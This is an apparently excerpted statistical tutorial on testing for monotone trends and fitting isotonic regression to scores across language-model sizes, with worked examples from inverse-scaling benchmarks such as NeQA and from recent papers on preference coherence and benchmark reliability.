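Var(T) = (B(N) − ΣB(nᵢ)) (B(N) − ΣB(mⱼ)) / 36B(N) + (A(N) − ΣA(nᵢ)) (A(N) − ΣA(mⱼ)) / 8A(N).

The mean stays the same. The permutation test needs no correction, because the reshuffled marks contain the same ties as the original ones.

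### The trend in the NeQA row

The four PaLM models answered 131, 139, 87 and 120 of the 300 NeQA questions correctly. Each pair of models gives 300 × 300 = 90,000 comparisons, so the expected value of each U under the null hypothesis is 45,000.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Change in correct answers | U | U − 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8B | +8 | 46,200 | +1,200 |
| 1B | 62B | −44 | 38,400 | −6,600 |
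| 1B | 540B | −11 | 43,350 | −1,650 |
| 8B | 62B | −52 | 37,200 | −7,800 |
| 8B | 540B | −19 | 42,150 | −2,850 |
| 62B | 540B | +33 | 49,950 | +4,950 |

The sum is T = 257,250, which is 12,750 below the null mean of 270,000. With the correction for ties, the standard deviation is 5,688, so z = −2.24 and the two-sided p is 0.025. A permutation test gives a p of about 0.027. More than half of the 540,000 comparisons are ties, so omitting the correction would change z to −1.90 and p to 0.057. All of these z and p values assume independent samples, although the four models answered the same questions.

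The result is evidence of an overall decline, but the decline is small. The larger model wins 47.6 per cent of all comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The evidence also depends heavily on the 62B model. Without it, z is −0.91 and p is about 0.37. Since NeQA is one of eleven tasks, a p of 0.025 would not be significant after a standard correction for eleven tests.

The evidence that the four models differ is much stronger than the evidence that their scores decline with size. Pearson's chi-square statistic is 21.8 with three degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.00007). The square of the trend z accounts for only 5.0 of this. The rest comes from departures from a steady decline, mostly the very low score at 62B.

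The trend test can't show whether the decline is unbroken. A family with 132, 124, 114 and 107 correct answers would get worse at every step but have the same T, z and p as PaLM, because the statistic adds up six comparisons and many different sets of six have the same sum. For NeQA, two of the six are positive, and the four negative ones outweigh them.

### The Cochran–Armitage test for yes/no outcomes

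For yes/no outcomes, many researchers use a test that William Cochran and Peter Armitage developed in the 1950s. It assigns each model a number tᵢ for its position on the size axis and checks whether correct answers are concentrated towards one end. Let cᵢ be the number of correct answers from model i, p̂ the share of correct answers over all models, and t̄ the average position, weighted by the number of answers. The statistic and its null variance are

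C = Σ tᵢ(cᵢ − nᵢp̂)

Var(C) = p̂(1 − p̂) Σ nᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)².

With equally spaced positions and the same number of questions for every model, this is the Jonckheere–Terpstra test in another form. Suppose each of k models answers n questions. The larger model wins a comparison when it is right and the smaller one is wrong, which happens cⱼ(n − cᵢ) times. The two tie when both are right or both wrong, which happens cᵢcⱼ + (n − cᵢ)(n − cⱼ) times. Adding half the ties to the wins gives

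Uᵢⱼ = n²/2 + (n/2)(cⱼ − cᵢ).

The first term is the null mean. In the sum over all pairs, each cᵢ enters with a plus sign once for every smaller model and with a minus sign once for every larger one. Model i has i − 1 smaller models and k − i larger ones, so

T − E(T) = (n/2) Σ (2i − k − 1)cᵢ = n Σ (i − (k + 1)/2)cᵢ.

The last sum is C computed with positions 1, 2, …, k. For NeQA it is −42.5, and 300 × −42.5 = −12,750, as in the table above. The two z values differ only in the third decimal place, because the permutation variance contains an extra factor of N/(N − 1).

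This result also fills a gap in Terpstra's paper, which gave a variance for tied marks but did not prove that the normal approximation holds for them. With yes/no answers, T is a weighted sum of counts of correct answers, so it is approximately normal when the samples are large.

If the models answered different numbers of questions, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test corresponds to a Cochran–Armitage test with unequally spaced model positions. Each model's position is the average rank of its answers when all N answers are ordered by model size.

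The result of the Cochran–Armitage test depends on the position the researcher assigns to each model size. On NeQA, using the logarithm of the parameter count spaces PaLM's sizes almost evenly and gives z = −2.20. Using the raw parameter counts (1, 8, 62 and 540 billion) gives z = −0.37 and p = 0.71, because the three smaller models are then so close together that the test mostly compares the largest model with the average of the others. Researchers should therefore fix the positions before they see the scores, and equal spacing is a sensible default when the claim is only about order.

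### Page's test, when every model answers the same questions

Some questions are much harder than others, and in a comparison of separate samples these differences are noise. Ellis Page's test of 1963 removes them by comparing models only within a question:

1. For each question, rank the k models from 1 (worst) to k (best). Models that tie share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up each model's ranks over all m questions to get Rᵢ.
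3. Compute L = Σ i·Rᵢ, which is large when the larger models have the higher ranks.

Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the models on a question is equally likely. L then has mean mk(k + 1)²/4 and, without ties, variance mk²(k + 1)²(k − 1)/144.

Pairing the scores by question can make a trend much easier to detect. Suppose three models answer three questions, and the score is the probability in per cent that a model gives to the honest answer. The small model scores 10, 40 and 70, the medium one 20, 50 and 80, and the large one 30, 60 and 90. The score rises with size on every question, but it varies more between questions than between models. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which ignores the pairing, gives z = 1.0. In Page's test, the statistic L takes its highest possible value, which has a probability of 1 in 6³, or about 0.005, under the null hypothesis.

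For yes/no answers, Page's L differs from its null mean by k/2 times the Cochran–Armitage statistic, so the two tests agree on the direction. Their p-values may differ because the variance of L depends on which questions each model got right. The percentages Wei and colleagues published don't show this, so they aren't enough to compute Page's test for the NeQA row.

Page wrote his alternative hypothesis as a strict order, with every model differing from the next. *The Page test is not a trend test*, a software manual page on R-universe, points out that the hypothesis should allow adjacent models to be equal. L can therefore be significant when three models perform equally and only the fourth is better.

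*Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) applies an exact version of the test to TabPFN, a series of models for tabular data. It tests whether the best gain from feature engineering, the manual construction of better input columns, shrinks from one version to the next. Benchmark datasets take the place of questions, and the p-value is calculated from every possible reordering of the versions within each dataset. The versions are ordered by release date, so a decline would be a trend over time, not necessarily over size.

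### Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients, with one score per model

Many papers publish only one number per model. Kendall's coefficient τ takes all pairs of models, subtracts the number of pairs in which the larger model scores lower from the number in which it scores higher, and divides by the number of pairs. Spearman's ρ compares each model's rank by size with its rank by score. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks and there are no ties, then

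ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (k(k² − 1)).

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ both run from −1 for an unbroken decline to +1 for an unbroken rise. On NeQA, the larger model scores higher in two of the six pairs of models and lower in four, so τ is −0.33. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores rank 3, 4, 1 and 2, where 1 is the lowest, so ρ is −0.6.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test is Kendall's test applied to individual answers, with all answers from one model tied in size. Terpstra derived the relation 2T − S = Σ nᵢnⱼ, where T is the Jonckheere–Terpstra statistic, S is the number of rising pairs of answers minus the number of falling ones, and nᵢ is the number of answers from model i. The documentation of an R function for the test, as reproduced by Quantargo, also gives Kendall's test on the group numbers as an equivalent command.

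The p-value changes a lot if the observations are models instead of answers. Four models can come in 24 orders, and 18 of them have a τ at least as far from zero as NeQA's, so the two-sided p is 0.75. For ρ it is 0.42. Even an unbroken decline over four models has a two-sided p of 2/24, or 0.083, so a family of four can never reach the 5 per cent level. A family of five can, because an unbroken decline then has a p of 2/120, or 0.017. MASK's correlation of about −0.60 is as large as NeQA's but comes from 27 models, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

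### Large effects that a trend test misses

For two models i < j, let εᵢⱼ be the probability that a random score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller model, minus the probability that it is lower. Terpstra, following the statistician Henry Mann, defined an upward trend as a positive sum of εᵢⱼ over all pairs. Some of the εᵢⱼ, or even most of them, can be zero or negative. Terpstra proved that the test's probability of detecting an upward trend approaches 1 as the data grow, if the average of the εᵢⱼ, weighted by sample size, is positive and does not shrink too fast. If the average is zero or negative, a sufficiently strict test can fail to detect the effect however much data there is.

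With yes/no answers, εᵢⱼ is pⱼ − pᵢ. Suppose four models have true accuracies of 80, 20, 20 and 80 per cent. The six differences are −60, −60, 0, 0, +60 and +60 points, which add up to zero. If each model answers 300 questions and scores exactly its true accuracy, the trend z is 0 and p is 1, while Pearson's chi-square statistic is 432. More questions would not help the trend test, because its expected z is zero at every sample size.

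PaLM's results on Modus Tollens come close to this. Despite the collapse at 8B, z is only −2.3, almost the same as for NeQA. The table below gives z for all six tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled U-shaped, based on question counts from McKenzie and colleagues and treating all answers as independent.

| Task | Questions | Trend z |
|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 300 | −2.2 |
| Modus Tollens | 1,236 | −2.3 |
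| Memo Trap | 936 | −6.4 |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | −13 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 315 | +12 |
| Sig Figs | 20,897 | +30 |

Four of these tasks have a net decline and two have a net rise. A U-shaped curve can have either, depending on how far the score recovers after its low point. The sizes of the z values are not comparable across tasks because z grows with the number of questions.

*LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of how often models break the formatting of code blocks in Markdown documents, provides an almost symmetric example. Its prompts ask for one code block, one nested block, several nested blocks or a mixture of elements. Qwen3-32B's failure rates on these four levels, averaged over the benchmark's three kinds of wrapping instruction, are about 73, 53, 52 and 74 per cent. A Cochran–Armitage test on these averages gives a z of about 0.1 because the fall and the rise nearly cancel.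 Someone who saw only the test result might conclude that the structure of the prompt has no effect, although the rates differ by more than 20 points.

### Trend tests in recent language-model studies

A significant trend test shows a trend along whichever variable the researchers chose, and in recent language-model papers this is often not size. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, studied whether models that see helpful documents during training come to depend on them. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions from four subjects. Each question came with eight documents, of which 0, 4 or 8 were from the question's own subject. They tested for a trend across this number, using the four subjects as blocks, much as Page's test uses questions.

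Two one-sided tests were run for each of the five model sizes. As the number of relevant training documents rose, accuracy without any documents at test time fell significantly at every size except 8B, where it dropped 1.7 points (p = 0.0645). The gap between accuracy with supporting documents and accuracy with misleading ones grew significantly at all five sizes. These results show that the effects occur in both small and large models, but neither test checks whether they change with size.

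The same paper also illustrates a risk of one-sided tests. Uzunoglu and colleagues used a one-sided Kendall's test to check whether the gradient norm, a measure of training effort, falls as the prompt contains more worked examples. On one arithmetic task τ was +0.26 and p was 0.99, which they describe as a nonsignificant trend. But a p of 0.99 in a test for a decrease corresponds to about 0.01 in a test for an increase, so the data contain fairly strong evidence of a rise, which a test for a decrease cannot detect. A researcher who tested only for inverse scaling would likewise miss evidence that larger models do better.

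*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) used the Cochran–Armitage test to check for a trend in false positives across five generations of Anthropic models that were looking for defects. The models are ordered by generation, and later ones differ from earlier ones in much more than size. The paper reports the test both for 24 runs per generation and for the 96 individual errors in them, so a reader can check whether the conclusion depends on what counts as an observation. It also reports Spearman correlations between two of its measures. Because one pair of models is out of order, it claims a strong correlation but not strict monotonicity.

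Published numbers are sometimes enough to test for a trend with model size. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment, going from 0 to 8 relevant documents widened the accuracy gap between supporting and misleading documents by 42.8 points in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 25.6 at 1.7 billion, 23.3 at 4 billion, 23.6 at 8 billion and 18.0 at 14 billion. The larger model has the smaller increase in nine of the ten pairs, so τ is −0.8, with an exact two-sided p of 0.083. This is weak evidence that larger models are less prone to the effect. The ordering could also change if accuracy were put on another scale, because each of the five numbers is a difference between accuracies.

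## Which monotone curve fits the data best?

A trend test gives a direction and a p-value, but no curve. NeQA's trend is downward, but PaLM's four scores rise, fall and rise again, so it isn't obvious what a steady decline through them would look like. Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the data among those that never decrease, or among those that never increase.

Let s₁, …, sₖ be the scores from the smallest model to the largest, and w₁, …, wₖ positive weights. The non-decreasing fit consists of the values g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₖ that minimise

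Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)².

For the non-increasing fit, the inequalities are reversed. Each fit has exactly one solution, which depends on the order of the models but not on their parameter counts. If the scores are already in the required order, the best fit is the scores themselves.

If all models answered the same number of questions, the weights are equal. Otherwise the more precise scores should count for more. In *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data*, Vittorietti, Hidalgo and colleagues (2020) weight each group by its number of measurements divided by their relative variance, which gives the maximum-likelihood fit for normally distributed data. They measured crystal distortion in small squares of a steel surface and grouped the squares by the number of carbide particles in them. The averages for zero to three particles were 0.815, 0.833, 0.870 and 0.854. The last two are out of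 order, so the fit replaces both with 0.867. This is higher than their plain average of 0.862 because the 0.870 comes from 54 squares and the 0.854 from only 18, which also varied more.

### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Several groups of statisticians worked out the solution independently in the 1950s, as Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, recount. The standard method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

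1. Treat each model as a block of its own, with its score as the block's value.
2. Find two neighbouring blocks whose values are in the wrong order.
3. Merge them, and give the merged block the weighted average of all the scores in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pair of neighbouring blocks is in order. Each model's fitted value is the value of its block.

A merge can create a new violation, because the merged average may be out of order with the block before it. On NeQA this happens in the non-decreasing fit but not in the non-increasing one. The tables show correct answers out of 300.

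| Non-increasing fit | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 131 | 139 | 87 | 120 |
| Merge 1B and 8B, because 139 is above 131 | 135 | 135 | 87 | 120 |
| Merge 62B and 540B, because 120 is above 87 | 135 | 135 | 103.5 | 103.5 |
| Fit in per cent | 45.0 | 45.0 | 34.5 | 34.5 |

| Non-decreasing fit | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 131 | 139 | 87 | 120 |
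| Merge 8B and 62B, because 87 is below 139 | 131 | 113 | 113 | 120 |
| Merge 1B with that block, because 113 is below 131 | 119 | 119 | 119 | 120 |
| Fit in per cent | 39.7 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 40.0 |

A formula gives the same values without any merging. For a non-decreasing fit with equal weights,

gᵢ = max over a ≤ i of ( min over b ≥ i of the average of sₐ, …, s_b ).

For the 62B model, the averages that start at 1B are 119 (ending at 62B) and 119.25 (ending at 540B), so their minimum is 119. The minimum is 113 for averages that start at 8B and 87 for those that start at 62B. The largest of these three minima is 119, as in the table.

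### Why proportions have the same fit

Least squares is an odd criterion for yes/no answers. A more natural one is the likelihood, the probability of the observed counts if the fitted accuracies were the true ones. With cᵢ correct answers out of nᵢ, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

Σ [cᵢ ln pᵢ + (nᵢ − cᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

The algorithm also maximises the likelihood when each model is weighted by its number of questions. If two models must share one accuracy, the likelihood is highest at their pooled share of correct answers, (c₁ + c₂)/(n₁ + n₂), which is the weighted average from step 3.

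Neighbours in the wrong order must share a value on the best-fitting curve. For example, 8B scored 46.3 per cent and 62B scored 29.0. Suppose a non-decreasing curve gives 8B a lower value than 62B. Then 8B's value is below 46.3 or 62B's is above 29.0, since otherwise 8B's would be the higher of the two. Moving that value towards the observed score raises the likelihood and keeps the order intact until the two values meet, so a curve with a gap between them cannot be the best one. The same argument applies to merged blocks and to squared error.

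The result extends beyond these two criteria. *Online Isotonic Regression* (2016) notes that every Bregman divergence, a family of losses that includes squared error and the negative log-likelihood above, gives the same monotone fit. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove a similar result for scoring rules that reward a forecaster for stating the true probability, such as the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score and log loss can rank two models differently, but the same monotone curve through a row of accuracies is best under both.

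Jordan and colleagues point out that this agreement is unusual. The best-fitting curve generally changes with the loss if the curve has a fixed form, such as a logistic curve, or if it may turn once.

The fit depends on which feature of the data it estimates. To estimate the median instead of the mean, the algorithm gives each merged block the median of its marks. The median is useful for graded honesty marks because, if the algorithm always takes the lower of two middle marks, any order-preserving rescaling of the marks changes the fitted values in the same way.

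### What rescaling does to the fit

Because the algorithm averages scores, a monotone rescaling can change the fit. Suppose a small model scores 4 and a large one scores 1. The non-decreasing fit gives both 2.5. On the square-root scale, the scores are 2 and 1 and the fit is 1.5, which is 2.25 on the original scale.

The choice of scale can also change the blocks, and even whether the non-decreasing fit rises at all. NeQA's fit has a small step at the end, from 119 to 120 correct answers. Squaring the four accuracies before the fit makes the average of the first three higher than the fourth, so the algorithm merges all four models into one block. Converted back to accuracy, the fit is 40.3 per cent at every size.

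The likelihood fit for proportions avoids this problem. Writing each probability as log-odds changes neither the counts nor how probable they are, and it keeps the order of the models. The best curve is therefore the same in different units, with 34.5 per cent written as −0.64. Averaging the log-odds of the observed accuracies is a different calculation. It would give 34.3 per cent for the last two NeQA models, and it would fail for Modus Tollens, because PaLM's 8B model scored 0 per cent and the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity.

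### Flat stretches

A flat stretch means the observed scores there were tied or in the wrong order, so the best-fitting monotone curve replaces them with their average. It doesn't mean the models perform equally. The non-increasing fit to NeQA has two flat stretches. The models differ by 8 correct answers in one and by 33 in the other, but the fit alone doesn't show this. Modus Tollens is a more extreme case. PaLM's three larger models scored 0.0, 57.7 and 76.0 per cent, and the non-increasing fit gives each of them 44.6 per cent.

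The non-decreasing fit often rises even when the models have the same true accuracy. If four such models each answered the same number of questions, random variation makes the fit rise at least once about three quarters of the time.

The fit also exaggerates the overall change in the direction the researcher imposed, because the first value of a non-increasing fit is never below the first score and the last is never above the last score. PaLM's NeQA accuracy falls by 3.7 points from the smallest model to the largest, but the fitted curve falls by 10.5. The 10.5-point fall should not be quoted as the effect of size.

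### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

Treating a merged block as one large sample can give a misleading confidence interval. The last two NeQA models together have 207 correct answers out of 600, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 30.7 to 38.3 per cent. Neither model's own score, 29.0 or 40.0 per cent, lies inside it. The calculation assumes that the two models have the same accuracy, but the algorithm merged them only because their scores were in the wrong order.

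The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data and repeating the analysis on each. It also fails where true accuracies are equal. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 40 per cent and answer 300 questions each. In about half of all possible samples the smaller model scores higher, and the non-decreasing fit replaces both scores with their average. On average, this makes the smaller model's fitted value 0.8 percentage points too low and the larger model's 0.8 points too high.

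Suppose the larger model leads by 4 points in the observed sample. The bootstrap uses this lead as the true difference, so it merges the models in only about 16 per cent of its resamples instead of half. Adding questions does not fix this, because the chance lead and the sampling error shrink at the same rate.

Mallick, Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Generalized Asymptotic Limit Theory and Inference for Isotonic Regression*, treat the related case of many observations along a continuous horizontal axis. How fast the error shrinks depends on how flat the true curve is. Where the curve has a clear slope, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. On flatter parts it takes closer to four times as much, and researchers usually don't know which case they are in. The ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent here too, and each proposed replacement has an extra requirement, such as a non-zero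 slope, a known limit on the flatness or equal error variances.

Mallick and colleagues recommend the HulC method, which splits the data into parts, fits a curve to each and reports the range of the fitted values at the chosen point. With six parts, the range misses the true value only if the six estimates are all too high or all too low. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability of this is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Mallick and colleagues prove that this condition holds in large samples for any finite degree of flatness, but their proof doesn't cover a perfectly level stretch of the curve.

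Their theory does not cover four model sizes with 300 questions each, so it is safer to report the raw accuracies with their own intervals and use the monotone fit as a description.

### Isotonic R-squared

Isotonic R² measures how closely the best monotone curve follows the scores. It is one minus the squared error around the fit, divided by the squared error around the overall average:

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)².

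For NeQA, R² is 0.63 with the non-increasing fit and 0.0005 with the non-decreasing fit. The 0.63 is less impressive than it seems, because a monotone curve is flexible and there are only four scores. If four scores are drawn independently from one normal distribution, a monotone fit in a direction chosen beforehand has an average R² of 0.36, and choosing the better direction afterwards raises that average.

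R² can also be high when the curve turns. Wei and colleagues count Memo Trap and Resisting Correction as U-shaped, and both curves rise at the end, yet the non-increasing fits to them have R² values of 0.87 and 0.78. R² also depends on squared distances, so it can change when the scores are rescaled.

### Preference ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use isotonic R² and two other measures to test an earlier claim that language models acquire coherent preferences as they get larger. They argue that if a model prefers one outcome to another, improving the preferred outcome should not reverse that preference.

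They had Claude Opus 4.6 write "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders after checks with GPT-5.5. The tested model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed comparison statements. They repeated every choice 20 times, with the options swapped in half of the repeats. This gives 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement. Each curve has seven win rates, which should not fall as the outcome improves. The horizontal axis is the ladder step, not model size.

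The measures, averaged over 16 model configurations, were:

- Strict monotonicity, the share of curves that never decrease, was 59.5 per cent. (Despite the name, ties are allowed.) It ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent.
- Isotonic R² was 0.932.
- A one-sided Jonckheere–Terpstra test found a significant rise in 77.2 per cent of curves.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to the steps of the ladder but do not keep them in order. The first and second results are compatible because one tiny dip makes a curve fail the first measure but barely affects the second. In their example, win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 are not monotone but give an R² of 0.9996. They acknowledge that some failures may also come from neighbouring steps that a model cannot tell apart.

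Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict monotonicity, 80.1 per cent, but the lowest share of significant trends, 58.0 per cent, probably because many of its curves are flat. If a model always rejects the comparison statement, all seven win rates are 1, so the curve counts as monotone even though it has no trend. Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's average curves as notably flat.

Their R² has another weakness: it is the larger of the values for a rising and a falling fit, so a model whose preference for an outcome fell with every improvement would score a perfect 1. They use this to explain why GLM-4.5 Base has an R² of 0.964 but only 10.1 per cent monotone curves, and call its trend "wrongly-directed". But the one-sided test found a significant rise in 87.4 per cent of that model's curves, so most of them probably rise with small dips. The R² of the rising fit alone would help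 to settle this.

Three sizes of GPT-5.4 allow a comparison by model size:

| Measure | Reasoning | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity (%) | Off | 25.3 | 54.1 | 41.3 |
| Strict monotonicity (%) | On | 58.2 | 74.3 | 58.6 |
| Isotonic R² | Off | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.880 |
| Isotonic R² | On | 0.928 | 0.962 | 0.914 |
| Significant trends (%) | Off | 86.1 | 82.3 | 77.2 |
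| Significant trends (%) | On | 76.8 | 70.0 | 66.3 |

The first two measures rise and then fall, whether reasoning is on or off, while the share of significant trends falls at every step. The shape of the scaling curve therefore depends on how coherence is measured. With reasoning off, the best non-decreasing fit to strict monotonicity is 25.3, 47.7 and 47.7 per cent. This fit is flat from Mini to Standard, although the measured value drops by 12.8 points. Ajayi and colleagues give no margin of error for that drop. They also warn that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to size.

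### One curve per question

A benchmark average can hide very different patterns on individual questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, therefore fit a separate non-decreasing curve to each question. Their main series is six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, ordered by accuracy on each benchmark. Each model answers every question 20 times, and the share of correct answers is its score on that question.

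The fitted curve shows where along the series a question becomes solvable. Hu and colleagues record the point where the curve has made half of its total rise, and the distance over which it makes the middle half of that rise. There is no such point if the fit is completely flat, as it was for 62 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

A flat fit can mean that all the models fail, that all succeed, or that the results contradict the assumed order. On one question about logical fallacies, the six models gave 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1 correct answers out of 20. The algorithm merges these scores into a flat line at 10, although no model scored near 10. Two of the answer options were names for the same fallacy, and the answer key accepted only one. Hu and colleagues keep the raw scores next to the fit so that they can find such cases.

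Another question asks how many reports someone staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m., but its answer key wrongly assumed that the work ended at 11 a.m. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts of answers marked correct are 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the best non-increasing fit is 12.5, 12.5, 3, 0, 0 and 0. This fit looks like strong inverse scaling, even though the three largest models gave the correct answer every time.

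## Is the curve monotone throughout?

Isotonic regression fits a monotone curve to any row of scores, even one that is clearly not monotone, so the evidence comes from two likelihood-ratio tests. One compares the monotone curve with a flat line, and the other compares it with the raw scores.

The statistician D. J. Bartholomew published the comparison with a flat line in 1959, and Chacko's *Testing Homogeneity Against Ordered Alternatives* extended it. *Testing For and Against an Order Restriction on Multinomial Parameters* (1978) covers both comparisons.

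### The two statistics

The tests use three hypotheses, each a special case of the next. *Equality* means size has no effect, *unbroken decline* means p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₖ, and *no restriction* allows any accuracies. Unbroken decline includes equality because, unlike inverse scaling, it doesn't require accuracy to fall anywhere.

The *equality test* tests the null hypothesis of equality across model sizes against the alternative of unbroken decline. The *order test* tests the null hypothesis of unbroken decline against an unrestricted alternative. For positive scaling, both tests use an unbroken rise instead of a decline.

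Let p̂ be the share of correct answers over all models, gᵢ the non-increasing fit and sᵢ = cᵢ/nᵢ the observed accuracy. The statistics are

T_equality = 2 Σ [cᵢ ln(gᵢ/p̂) + (nᵢ − cᵢ) ln((1 − gᵢ)/(1 − p̂))]

T_order = 2 Σ [cᵢ ln(sᵢ/gᵢ) + (nᵢ − cᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − gᵢ))].

Each test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from moving to the less restrictive hypothesis. Colombi and Forcina (2014) point out in *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables* that the two statistics add up to the usual likelihood-ratio statistic for any difference between the models. The two tests therefore split the evidence against equality into a part that a decline can explain and a part that it can't. Writing the accuracies as log-odds changes neither statistic.

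### Where the chi-bar-square distribution comes from

If two models have equal true accuracies, the smaller one scores higher about half the time. The non-increasing fit then equals the scores, and T_equality is a chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom. Otherwise, the fit is flat and T_equality is 0. The null distribution is therefore an even mixture of zero and a chi-square, which makes the test a one-sided comparison of two proportions.

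With more models, the number of distinct levels in the fit plays the same role. Agresti and Coull (1996), in *Order-Restricted Tests for Stratified Comparisons of Binomial Proportions*, give the argument:

1. Suppose the fit has ℓ levels. Merging the models that share a level leaves ℓ groups, and T_equality is the ordinary statistic for comparing them.
2. For a fixed grouping, that statistic has a chi-square distribution with ℓ − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples.
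3. The data determine the grouping, so the overall distribution is a mixture. The weight on each chi-square is the probability that the fit has that number of levels.

In the second step, the statistic still has a chi-square distribution even though a particular grouping occurs only when the scores fall in a particular pattern. The grouping depends on the direction of the random error and the statistic depends on its length, and the two are independent for normally distributed errors.

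T_order has the same weights in reverse. If the fit has ℓ levels, the algorithm has removed k − ℓ differences between models, and T_order measures their size with k − ℓ degrees of freedom. For four models with the same number of questions, the mixtures are:

| Levels in the fit | Probability if all four are equal | Degrees of freedom, equality test | Degrees of freedom, order test |
|---|---|---|---|
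| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 11/24 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 3 | 0 |

The last weight is 1/24 because four levels occur only if the scores already decline at every step, which is one of 24 equally likely orders. The other weights follow from the rule that the k-th model adds a level with probability 1/k. The probability of two levels among four models is therefore ¼ × ⅓ + ¾ × ½ = 11/24, where ⅓ and ½ are the probabilities of one and two levels among three models.

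The numerators 6, 11, 6 and 1 are Stirling numbers, as defined in *Random cones in high dimensions II* (2021). They count the ways to arrange four objects in one, two, three and four cycles respectively. In geometry, the same weights describe the region x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, and *Conic intrinsic volumes of Weyl chambers* (2020) derives them from the angles at that region's faces.

Boswell and Brunk (1969) showed that T_equality converges in distribution to Bartholomew's mixture when the samples are equal in size and come from any one-parameter exponential family, which covers yes/no outcomes. The mixture's weights change if the models answered different numbers of questions. Colombi and Forcina recommend simulation when there are more than about 15 inequalities, because exact calculation becomes very hard.

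The test gets its power from the mixture. With four models, the equality test rejects at the 5 per cent level when its statistic is above 4.53, while a chi-square test that ignores the order rejects only above 7.81. If the true accuracies decline at every step, the two statistics become identical in large samples, so the lower threshold only adds power. Agresti and Coull tested a drug at three doses in 13 medical centres. Assuming that the dose had a similar effect in every centre, they got a p-value of 0.070 when they used the order of the doses and 0.147 when they ignored it. Their counts were too small for the chi-bar-square approximation, so they estimated both p-values from 50,000 random tables with the same totals.

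### Why equality is the least favourable case

Unlike the equality test, the order test has a null hypothesis that contains many curves, from a flat line to a steep decline, and the statistic has a different distribution under each. A valid p-value has to hold for all of them, so it must come from the *least favourable* case, where large values of the statistic are most likely, which here is equality (a flat line).

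Let the scores be a true non-increasing row μ plus random errors e, and let m be the best non-increasing fit to e alone. The sum of two non-increasing rows is non-increasing, so μ + m is a candidate for the fit to the scores. Its distance from the scores is the distance between e and m. The best fit is at least as close, so T_order is never larger than it would be with the same errors if all the models had equal true scores. This argument is exact for normal errors with known variances. For multinomial data, *Testing For and Against an Order Restriction on Multinomial Parameters* reports that equality is least favourable in large samples.

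This protection reduces the test's power when the true curve has steep steps. Suppose four models have true accuracies of 80, 60, 35 and 40 per cent, and each answers 300 questions. Accuracy rises at the last step, but the order test rejects a monotone decline only about 11 per cent of the time. The test allows for chance reversals at every step, even the first two, where the drops are so steep that reversals are practically impossible.

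The method in *Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and colleagues, 2018) recovers some of this power. It compares T_order with a single chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are k − ℓ, the number of levels lost in the observed fit. The only mixture weight it requires is the probability that the scores are already in order. With four models that probability is 1/24, so a 5 per cent test can use the chi-square quantile for 24/23 × 5 per cent. Other statisticians proposed this method in the 1980s and conjectured that it was valid, and Al Mohamad and colleagues proved it for normal data. In the example it raises the power from 11 to about 25 per cent, but the mixture has more power against some other curves. With three means, Al Mohamad and colleagues found that their method's power ranged from 11 percentage points above the mixture's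 to 7 points below it, depending on the true means.

### Both tests on the NeQA row

The PaLM models gave 131, 139, 87 and 120 correct answers. The non-increasing fit to these counts is 135, 135, 103.5 and 103.5. The table gives the results for a decline and for a rise, with the four samples treated as independent.

| Null hypothesis | Alternative | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Unbroken decline | 13.8 | 0.0005 |
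| Unbroken decline | No restriction | 8.5 | 0.017 |
| Equality | Unbroken rise | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Unbroken rise | No restriction | 22.3 | 0.00002 |

The first p-value, for example, is 11/24 × 0.0002 + 1/4 × 0.0010 + 1/24 × 0.0031, where the decimals are the probabilities that chi-square variables with one, two and three degrees of freedom exceed 13.8.

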